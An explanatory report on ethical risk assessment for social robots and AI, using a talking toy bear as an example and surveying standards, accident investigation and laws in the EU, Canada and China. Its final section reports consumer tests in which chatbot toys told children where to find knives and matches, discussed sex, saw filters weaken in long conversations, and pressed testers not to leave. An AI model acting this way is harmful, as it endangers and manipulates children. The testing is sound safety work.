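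No human operator does everything that the talking bear does, but a team can compare the bear with a person one function at a time. If an entertainer told their small daughter every day that he loved her, because his employer had found that this kept her playing, most parents would object without needing a scale. A team that would also object has a good reason to stop the bear saying it loves the child, whether it rates the risk medium or low.

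## How are the risks reduced, and how is that shown?

A team that finds a risk too high has to change something and then show that the change worked. BS 8611 takes its order of preference for these changes from machinery safety. Engineers remove a hazard by design if they can. If they can't, they add a guard or some other protective measure. They rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that is left.

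### Design first, warnings last

Suppose a toymaker is worried that children will become dependent on its talking bear. The three steps might look like this:

1. **Design:** the bear never sounds sad when the child puts it down, and never begs her to stay.
2. **Protective measure:** the bear ends each session after 30 minutes, whatever the child says.
3. **Information:** a leaflet tells parents to limit playing time and describes the signs of dependence.

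The design change protects every child without anyone having to do anything. The time limit works as long as parents leave it switched on, though a child may still spend the rest of the day waiting for the bear. The child cannot read the leaflet, so it works only if a parent reads it, remembers it months later, recognises the signs and takes the bear away from a crying child.

Experience with industrial robots also suggests that warnings have limited effect. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites an older analysis of accidents in which people often misread instructions and labels or failed to see them. Many also skipped precautions that took time, or grew complacent after working safely beside something dangerous for years. A parent gets only a leaflet, not the training courses that operators of industrial robots have to take. Complacency is also more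 likely when the risk is dependence, which can develop over months while nothing seems wrong.

Families cannot prevent some harms, however carefully they read the product information. Moxie was a robot designed to form strong emotional bonds with children, and its service was shut down. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 72 people in the United States about who is responsible when such a bond breaks. A notice on the box that the service might end would have informed parents, but it would not have eased the loss for a child who already loved the robot. A company could do more by designing the robot to keep some functions without the service.

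Designers cannot always start with the first step. A toy like Purrble works only if the child cares for it, so its designers have to accept some attachment and focus on limiting it.

### Measures that create new hazards

The toymaker could also have the bear monitor the child for dependence. It could record how long she plays, how often she asks for the bear at night and how upset she sounds when a session ends, and then alert her parents. This might catch a problem early, but it would also create a detailed record of a small child's moods. That record could be stolen, and the company could use it to learn what keeps her playing. Her parents might also rely on the bear too much, as with RoboTed's child minder function. A bear that only counted minutes, and showed the total only when a parent asked for it, would be less intrusive, but it would miss a child who plays very little and still cannot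 sleep without the bear.

Winfield and Winkle's bear that "needs to sleep" has a similar drawback, since it limits play by suggesting that the bear gets tired. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes a fictional case with two more such drawbacks. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. One reason is that a cleaner has regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant to control infection, almost certainly damaging its sensors. The investigators' recommendations include more sensitive microphones, so that the robot can hear Rose from further away. The recommendations do not mention that these microphones would also pick up more of her private conversations.

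After adding each protective measure, machinery engineers check whether it has created another hazard. An ethical assessment needs the same check, and the team should include the people who would have to live with the measure. Rose, for example, might prefer a button near the kitchen floor to a robot that hears everything.

### Built to specification, and right for its users

Engineers use verification to check that a product meets its specification, and validation to check that it does what its users need. If the specification requires the bear to stop after 30 minutes, an engineer can verify this with a stopwatch. Validation would check whether the limit makes children less dependent on the bear. The bear could stop on time every time and still fail validation, for example if children spent the rest of the evening pleading for it.

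A vague specification makes even verification difficult. For example, engineers cannot verify that "the child must not become too attached" until somebody has defined "too attached".

*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* lists six methods that the 2016 edition of BS 8611 suggests. BSI (2023) has since revised the clause they come from. The table applies the six methods to the bear's time limit.

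| Method | What it could establish | Can it test a psychological or social claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification | The bear always stops after 30 minutes | No |
| Compliance tests | The bear meets a given standard | Only if the standard includes a measure of the harm |
| Legal assessment | The company may lawfully record playing times | No |
| Expert guidance | A child psychologist expects the limit to help | It can predict the result but not test it |
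| User validation | Children with the limit become less dependent than children without it | Yes, mainly psychological claims |
| Economic and social assessment | Families who own the bear spend as much time together as before | Yes, mainly social claims |

Only the last two methods can produce direct evidence about dependence or family life. They are also likely to be the slowest and most expensive, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to rely on the other four.

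The guide also describes an "ethical verification system", a separate program that monitors the robot's actions while the robot is running. A robot could have several, for example one for privacy and another for environmental effects, but somebody would have to decide what happens when they conflict. A privacy monitor might delete recordings that a well-being monitor needed to notice a child's distress.

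User validation is hard to do well, even for researchers. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) studied whether a robot's simulated emotions deceive people or make them attached to it. They took the humanoid robot Pepper to two retirement villages, where residents met it eight times over four weeks as a learning companion. The researchers analysed results from 14 people. Ten saw Pepper both with and without emotional behaviour, and four saw it only without it.

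The emotional behaviour made no apparent difference to how people perceived the robot or how attached they became, and their attachment did not seem to grow over time. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. They had no direct measure of deception, so they inferred it from questionnaires about other things, and they acknowledge that questionnaires alone cannot establish whether people were deceived.

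Individual results varied more than the overall finding suggests. Five residents had low attachment to Pepper, seven had medium and two had high. Losing Pepper would probably not distress residents much on average, but it might distress the two who were highly attached. They would also have been hard to identify beforehand. On a standard measure of how people form bonds, one had a "secure" style and the other a "fearful" one, and other residents with the same styles had low attachment.

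The choice of participants also matters. Van Maris and colleagues were studying typical ageing, so they excluded two people who had scored poorly on a test of cognitive function. This was reasonable for their purposes, but a company that sells robots to care homes should not exclude such people, since people with dementia may be the most easily deceived. The company should decide before the trial which groups to examine and what result would count as failure for each, so that it cannot choose the most favourable average after seeing the results.

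### Putting the evidence into an argument

By this stage a team may have test results, expert opinions and legal advice, but no clear way to combine them. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated setting. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

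Porter and colleagues designed a template for an ethical version and illustrated it with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station. The template's top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. By this they mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Five further arguments support the claim.

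| Argument | Claim | Possible evidence for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The groups that are supposed to benefit really do | Data on passengers' mobility and local air quality |
| Harm | The service causes no unjustified harm | Safety tests, then monitoring of injuries and privacy |
| Autonomy | It does not unduly restrict people's control over their lives | Signs that people can refuse the service, and can stop a faulty car |
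| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and restrictions are fairly distributed | A record of what the affected groups agreed, and on what conditions |
| Transparency | People can get the information they need to check the other claims | Records of design decisions and explanations of the car's behaviour |

The team breaks each claim into smaller ones until it reaches claims that evidence can support. For a harm, it has to show that it has identified the right kind, estimated its likelihood and severity, and arranged to monitor it for as long as the service runs. An ethical risk assessment could supply much of this. The autonomy argument covers matters that a list of harms might miss. For example, a woman travelling alone at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, so the team has to find out which facts passengers want taken into account.

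The arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy each produce a table of who is affected and how. The justice argument uses all three tables, in three steps:

1. The team removes unacceptable combinations of roles, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from Hansson. No group should bear only risks. Taxi drivers who may lose their jobs, for instance, must get some benefit or meaningful compensation.
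2. It checks that the service will not entrench existing inequalities, for example by being convenient for everyone except disabled passengers.
3. Specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss what remains and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

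Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet meet this demanding standard. They had not settled how to measure psychological harm, lost autonomy or non-financial benefits, or applied the template to a real system. They also warn that the people with the loudest voices and most money could dominate the final discussion, and recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, take part. An ethicist without the power to stop the launch may not be enough, because a company that has already bought its cars has a strong interest in finding other people's objections unreasonable.

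### A case for a hiring system

*E-LENS*, by Jianlong Zhou and Fang Chen, describes a more detailed procedure and software for carrying it out. The procedure uses STPA to turn broad principles into requirements that somebody can check. The main example is transparency. One possible loss is that nobody can explain why a system made a particular choice. One "unethical AI action" that could lead to this loss is giving a wrong explanation, which might happen because the developers chose an unsuitable explanation method or used the wrong data. The resulting requirements include displaying an explanation beside each decision, with a measure of how faithfully it reflects the system's reasoning.

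The developer then answers a checklist of questions and supplies data for automated tests, such as measures of fairness. An ethics specialist reviews each answer, and the question turns green if the specialist is satisfied and red if not. The developer keeps revising the answers until the specialist and a regulator have no further objections. The software then produces a report.

Zhou and Chen applied this procedure to an AI system that shortlists job applicants. They describe the questions an assessor would ask and show the screen on which the assessor and the developer exchange comments. They report no fairness scores, no measure of the explanations' accuracy and no faults that the process uncovered or corrected. The case study shows how the software would handle an assessment, but Zhou and Chen did not test whether the hiring system was fair or whether the procedure would detect unfairness.

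The procedure also has no clear place for the job applicants. It is based on the requirements of "users", the people who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, who in this case are recruiters. Applicants would presumably belong to the general public, whom Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of how the parties depend on one another. An explanation that satisfies a recruiter may be useless to an applicant. The requirement to display explanations has the same weakness, because a demonstration can verify that one is displayed, but not that a rejected applicant can use it to challenge a mistake.

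### How a good argument can hide weak evidence

An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong. Suppose the toymaker claims that its bear does not make children dependent, and supports the claim with three facts: the time limit worked in every test, every box contains a leaflet about dependence, and no parent has complained. All three could be true even if the bear made thousands of children dependent, because none of them comes from observing children. On a diagram, the claim would still appear well supported, with three pieces of evidence beneath it. *E-LENS* mentions research on such weaknesses, called "assurance weakeners", which include logical fallacies and gaps in the evidence.

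Defenders of assurance cases usually argue that they make these gaps easier to find. A sceptical reader can trace the toymaker's claim to its evidence and see that something is missing, which is harder with a general statement that the company takes children's well-being seriously. Porter and colleagues also want teams to record uncertainty in their tables and take it into account when they decide.

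This defence is sound as long as a sceptical reader examines the case, but the company writes the case, chooses the evidence and may show the result to nobody outside. It would be better if someone whose pay does not depend on the launch tried to refute the case, starting with the claims about psychological and social harm. The team should also label any claim it has not tested as an assumption. If the case then rests mainly on assumptions, a trial would be more useful than a better argument.

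### After release

An assurance case applies to a stated use in a stated setting, so the team has to revisit it when either changes. A new chatbot would be a good reason to reassess the bear, as would a children's hospital deciding to buy the bears for patients who spend months away from home. Small changes in routine can matter too. A cleaner's disinfectant may have stopped Rose's robot from detecting her fall, though nobody would think of it as a modification to the robot.

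Winfield and Winkle describe ethical risk assessment as the other side of accident investigation, because assessors try to prevent the accidents that investigators would otherwise have to explain. The "ethical black box" that Winfield and Winkle wanted in RoboTed is meant to give investigators the evidence they need. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed in 2017 that all robots should carry one. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record what the robot senses, does and decides. Its designers call it ethical because they think it would be unethical not to have one.

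*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for the recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each record carries a date and time, and new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. The fields for motor positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images and the reasons for decisions are all optional, so the standard suits many kinds of robot, and the manufacturer of a child's toy can leave out the microphone and camera. But a recorder could also meet the draft standard without storing the reasons for any of the robot's decisions, which are often what an investigator most wants to know.

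### Investigating accidents

Aviation investigators try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, and they keep this separate from deciding who is to blame. Winfield and colleagues adapted the approach to robots in 2020, using Rose's fall as an example. The investigators interview witnesses, examine the robot's records and draw a graph of causes. To decide whether one event caused another, they consider whether the second would have happened without the first.

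The graph for Rose's accident shows that the robot did not cause her fall. It also shows four ways the robot might have learned of the fall, all of which failed: hearing her call, its own sensors, sensors around the flat, and an alarm bracelet that she had forgotten to put on. Even if the robot had heard her, it could not have raised the alarm, because it needed a connection to the flat's central hub, which kept failing. A manufacturer could easily have presented the four as separate protections in an assurance case, even though a single fault was enough to disable them all.

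Winfield (2022) found it puzzling that almost nobody had researched how to investigate robot accidents. RoboTIPS, a British project he took part in, began this research by staging accidents with volunteers. RoboTIPS (2025) briefly describes the first two. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot in Bristol, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it from the scene, the witnesses and the data.

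The second trial, in Oxford in June 2023, concerned a girl whose attachment to her robot dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team simulated only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators traced the dog's misbehaviour to a technical fault, but the trial did not test whether a recorder could help explain a child's dependence on a dog that was working properly.

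Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, give a fuller account of a third trial, held in February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker, Paul, wore a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then carried on working alone, against advice, until a box fell on his face. The organisers had secretly planned for a power cut to the suit to cause this accident. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, interviewed the witnesses and then studied the data.

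They explained the second accident with high confidence because every reading from the suit had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but a fault had prevented the box from recording his muscle sensors.

The trial also exposed weaknesses in the recorder. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power cut, but they also point out that a faulty recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to tell the two apart. The investigators found the muscle data hard to interpret and wanted an expert on such suits. They thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews to ask better questions, but warned that data can be persuasive and misleading because it shows only part of what happened.

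These trials show that investigators can use a black box to reconstruct a staged accident in a day. They are weaker evidence that other people could do it, because Carl Macrae, who led the 2024 investigation, had helped write the 2020 framework. Real accidents would also need investigators, and in 2020 Britain had no counterpart to its air accident investigators for accidents involving social robots. Winfield and colleagues doubted that the existing care and workplace regulators had the expertise. They proposed teams with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people use them, and an engineer from the manufacturer. A child psychologist could join if the robot was a toy. Without such a team, a family would depend on the manufacturer's willingness to explain what went wrong.

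## What do standards and laws require?

Most guidance on ethical risk assessment is voluntary. The European Union has postponed its main requirements to assess AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Canada already requires assessments from its federal departments, and China requires them from many organisations that develop AI.

### Voluntary standards

BS 8611 is guidance, and nobody can claim compliance with it. Two later international standards are also voluntary but, unlike BS 8611, do not start from a list of hazards.

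The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. A team that follows it starts from values, meaning things people care about, such as honesty or privacy:

1. The team describes how people will use the system and whom it could affect.
2. It asks those people, or others who can speak for them, what good or harm the system might do, how it might shape their character and what moral duties it involves. It then ranks the values that emerge.
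3. It turns the values into requirements that engineers can build and check.
4. It looks for ways the design could fail to meet the requirements, and changes the design to make failure less likely.

For the talking bear, parents might mention honesty. The team could then require the bear to tell any child who asks that it is a toy and has no feelings. A bear that avoided the question would fail, even if no one could show that a child had suffered. IEEE 7000 therefore handles wrongs that cause no damage, the main concern of Douglas and colleagues, better than BS 8611 does. Its weakness is that people may not mention everything that matters. Few parents would bring up battery recycling, for example, but a list of hazards would remind the team of it.

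ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. An organisation following it decides which systems need an assessment, who will carry it out, who must approve it and when to repeat it. The assessors describe the system's purpose, data, models and setting. They then identify the people the system could affect and record the likely benefits and harms to them, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse.

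A BS 8611 table has a row for each hazard, whereas an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment focuses more on who is affected, so assessors are less likely to overlook the friend who visits the bear's owner. The ISO guidance also covers software without a body, but it is less useful for robots.

An outside auditor can certify a company against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which requires impact assessments as part of managing AI. The auditor would check that the toymaker has a working assessment procedure but would not judge whether the bear is good for children.

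### The AI Act's risk management duty

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or deciding on welfare benefits. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that an outside body must check for safety before sale.

Article 9 applies to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. The order of preference for ways to reduce risk is the same as in BS 8611. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

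Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which extends the safety engineer's procedure to harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. But it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It does not list environmental damage, and a provider could comply without considering how many jobs its product might eliminate.

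The talking bear might not count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended text, AI that only assists users or adds convenience is not a safety component. A product also does not become high-risk just because an outside body must check it for radio interference. A bear with Wi-Fi and an affectionate chatbot could therefore fall outside Article 9, unless toy safety law required an outside check for another reason.

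If the bear inferred a child's emotions from her face or voice, it would probably be high-risk, because emotion recognition is one of the listed uses. A toymaker could therefore take on extra duties by teaching its bear to notice distress.

### The rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city that used AI to help decide welfare claims would normally have to carry out a FRIA, but a private employer that used AI to shortlist job applicants normally would not, although hiring is also a high-risk use.

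Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer. It must explain the arrangements for human oversight and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market, but does not need the authority's approval.

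A provider that breaches Article 9 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry this fine, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment depends largely on each country's own rules.

### When the European duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union delayed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready.

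| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 27, for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 9, for high-risk AI in regulated products; new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk duties, for older systems intended for public authorities |

Most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model if the first unit was lawfully on sale before the relevant date. A company could therefore launch a system in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without an Article 9 assessment. When software changes every month, regulators will have to decide which updates are significant.

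### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard that explains in detail how to assess a risk, which Article 9 does not do. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the engineering standards do. It counts damage to the environment or property only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights, so it is narrower than BS 8611.

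The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so the company that wants to sell the product decides how much risk is too much. An annex offers guidance on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

The German public could comment on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing from Germany's standards body, DIN. It was still a draft when that period ended. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC have allowed their committees to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. If a committee skips the vote, comments would have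 to wait for the next version, so the first could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

A companion standard on quality management is further ahead. Its approval vote closed in June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not harmonised, so following it does not yet give a provider the legal presumption.

### Machinery that causes stress or changes its behaviour

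The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that already required manufacturers to minimise operators' psychological stress. The regulation also requires them to address the stress of sharing a space with a machine or interacting with it. For example, if a warehouse robot rushes up behind workers but always stops before touching them, its manufacturer must still address the fear it causes.

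The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes as the machine learns. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment hazards from changes it can foresee when it sells the machine. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it. Where relevant, it must also communicate what it is about to do in a way that operators can understand.

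BS 8611 gives similar advice about learning robots, but the regulation makes it binding for machinery. The regulation covers psychological harm less fully than BS 8611 does. It addresses the stress of working with a machine but has no requirement about people becoming too attached to one.

The July 2026 amendment also removed machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Article 9. But the amendment calls them "health and safety requirements", so it is unclear how far they will protect other rights, such as privacy.

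### HUDERIA and the Canadian directive

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, is not binding, and both companies and governments can use it. The Council's committee on AI adopted it on 28 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* reports that the committee added the first part of a more detailed model, with structured questions, at its final meeting in November 2025.

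The Council of Europe's treaty on AI will bind the states that ratify it. Those states must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they do not have to use HUDERIA. CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies* says the treaty has not yet entered into force.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete the points-based questionnaire and publish the result before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Systems with higher scores must meet stricter conditions, such as expert review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. The directive does not apply to private companies, and a department that ignores it faces internal government measures instead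 of a fine.

### China's ethics review

China applies a form of research ethics review to AI development under rules that ten government departments issued on a trial basis in April 2026. The rules cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial translation.

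The person in charge of a project must submit a plan, an ethical risk assessment, and measures to prevent harm and respond to emergencies. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting. They consider whether the benefits justify the risks and whether the system is fair, controllable, transparent, accountable, and respectful of privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, require changes, or reject it. They generally review approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

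Unlike the American system, these rules apply to companies' own projects and require the assessment to cover the technology's expected uses.

However, the committee usually belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews. The organisation must let the committee work independently, but also provides its staff and budget. Geopolitechs says that the rules require every organisation that develops AI to have a committee, but the rules refer to an earlier, narrower regulation. That regulation, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, requires an organisation that works on AI to set up a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Organisations without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

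Three types of project also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems in situations that involve risks to safety or health.

Committees generally check these projects at least every six months. A project can skip the second review if it already needs another official approval that includes ethical requirements.

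Some of the harms that count are political. Under the earlier draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, reviewers had to confirm that a technology would not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A Chinese committee might therefore treat something as a hazard that an assessor elsewhere would regard as free speech.

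There is little evidence yet of how the reviews work in practice. The government began a pilot programme in selected regions in May. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) links the programme to concerns about algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence.

### China's guidelines for robots

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. A robot should carry a prominent mark identifying it as a robot, and must not imitate a human in a way that could mislead people, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). People must be able to take control of the robot and to pause, adjust or stop what it is doing.

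Developers of robots for children, older people or people with disabilities should guard against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (Wen, 2026) adds that these robots need a dedicated risk assessment and protective design. If a robot offers emotional interaction or long-term company, developers should assess whether users could become attached, depend on the relationship or find it hard to leave. They should also provide a way to end the relationship.

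Under the guidelines, developers should also not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This may be the most useful provision for companion toys, because it applies to the company's goals as well as the robot's behaviour. An inspector could check compliance by looking at what the developers measured and rewarded during training, without proving that any child had become dependent. The identification rule would help the talking bear's owner less, because the owner could still become attached to a labelled toy.

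The guidelines are probably advisory. Neither Xinhua nor Wen mentions a penalty. The expert committee that drafted them also wrote a 2024 guideline on brain–computer interfaces, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology offers to researchers for reference (*《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布*, 2024). Ethics committees could still use the robot guidelines when deciding whether to approve a project.

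Companion services already on sale face separate rules. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe measures on human-like AI that took effect on 15 July 2026 and place specific limits on services offering sustained emotional interaction.

### Better products or more paperwork?

A much narrower law in New York City provides some of the clearest evidence on compliance. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

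The other employers may not have broken the law. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a provider to register its system in a public database if the system is intended for a listed use but the provider decides it is not high-risk.

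In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden published a register of 303 uses of AI and automation in Canada's federal government, far more than the number of published impact assessments. But many of those uses do not involve decisions about individuals, so the gap does not show how many departments failed to comply.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that companies' desire for profit and fear of liability will weaken the assessments they carry out themselves. He still favoured requiring them, because regulators can learn from even imperfect records how companies build algorithmic systems and what rules might work. This is a good reason to collect the records, but it offers little reassurance to people who use the products in the meantime.

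The European Union concluded in 2026 that complying with the AI Act was a heavier burden than expected. It delayed the duties, allowed deployers to reuse parts of their data protection assessments in a FRIA, and told its AI Office to produce a questionnaire, including an automated version. The reuse and the questionnaire should help a small council complete an assessment, but they could also make it easier to complete one without much thought.

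The EU's scientific and ethics advisers warned in November 2026 against weakening existing laws. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls for effective enforcement and for Europe to become better able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The emphasis on independent evaluation is sensible, because Stanford's reviewers often found ethical issues that researchers had missed, and a longer form might not have revealed them. But neither the Stanford results nor the figures from New York and Canada show whether mandatory assessment reduces harm.

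### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Who must act | Which harms count | Does an outsider check? | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Nobody | Psychological, social and environmental | No | Nothing |
| IEEE 7000 | Nobody | Failure to respect the values people identify | Only if the organisation arranges it | It cannot claim to conform |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Harm to individuals, groups and society | Indirectly, if the organisation seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Possible loss of that certificate |
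| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a government requires it | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not automatically | No penalty of its own |
| China's robot guidelines | Robot developers, though probably only as advice | Over-reliance, manipulation, loss of privacy and loss of human control, among others | Possibly an ethics committee | No known penalty |
| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Harm to rights, health, finances and ecosystems | Experts review higher-scoring systems | Internal government measures |
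| AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | For some systems before sale; authorities can investigate others later | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible withdrawal from sale |
| AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Harm to fundamental rights | An authority receives the results but need not approve them | Depends largely on national rules |
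| Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Mainly manufacturers | Harm to health and safety, including psychological stress | For some categories, including certain safety components that learn | National penalties; possible withdrawal from sale |
| China's ethics review | Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks | Harm to dignity, public order, health, the environment, fairness and privacy | Government-appointed experts, for three types of project | Refusal or suspension; penalties under other laws |

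## How well does it foresee the harms that happen?

Ethical risk assessment is partly prediction, so one way to test it is to compare an assessment with what happened later. Talking toys allow a rough test, because Winfield and Winkle published their list of hazards for an imaginary toy bear in 2020, and companies now sell real toys, including bears, rabbits and robots, that talk to children through chatbots.

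### What testers found in 2025

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has surveyed toy safety for four decades, first tested toys with AI chatbots in 2025. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group bought four toys but fully tested only three, because one could not stay connected to the internet. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult topics, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that prolong play. They set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that allowed it.

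| Toy | Questions about dangerous objects | Long conversations on adult topics | When the tester tried to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio | Refused most, but suggested where to find plastic bags | Stayed within its limits | Sometimes proposed another activity |
| Miko 3, a small robot with a screen | Refused most, but suggested where to find plastic bags and matches | Remembered too little for a topic to develop | Sometimes objected, or offered to come along |
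| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | Suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex explicitly | Said goodbye and that it would be there later |

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In long test conversations, it introduced sexual ideas that the tester had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, so a toymaker that read its supplier's statements could have known to test for this.

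OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its results, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear and changed it after an internal safety audit (The National, 2025).

### What testers found in 2026

PIRG tested seven toys the following year. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports serious faults in two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny. Both talked explicitly about sex and helped testers look for hazardous household items. The panda, for example, listed ten places where there might be knives. Both toys' filters grew less reliable as conversations continued. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after its bunny failed a PIRG test in 2025, but PIRG judged the fix insufficient.

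Other toys had improved. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Miko 3 protested less when testers said goodbye, and parents could switch off its chatbot entirely. Privacy was still a problem. Curio's Grok and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and the pet photographed a researcher while in a mode that was supposed to prevent new photos.

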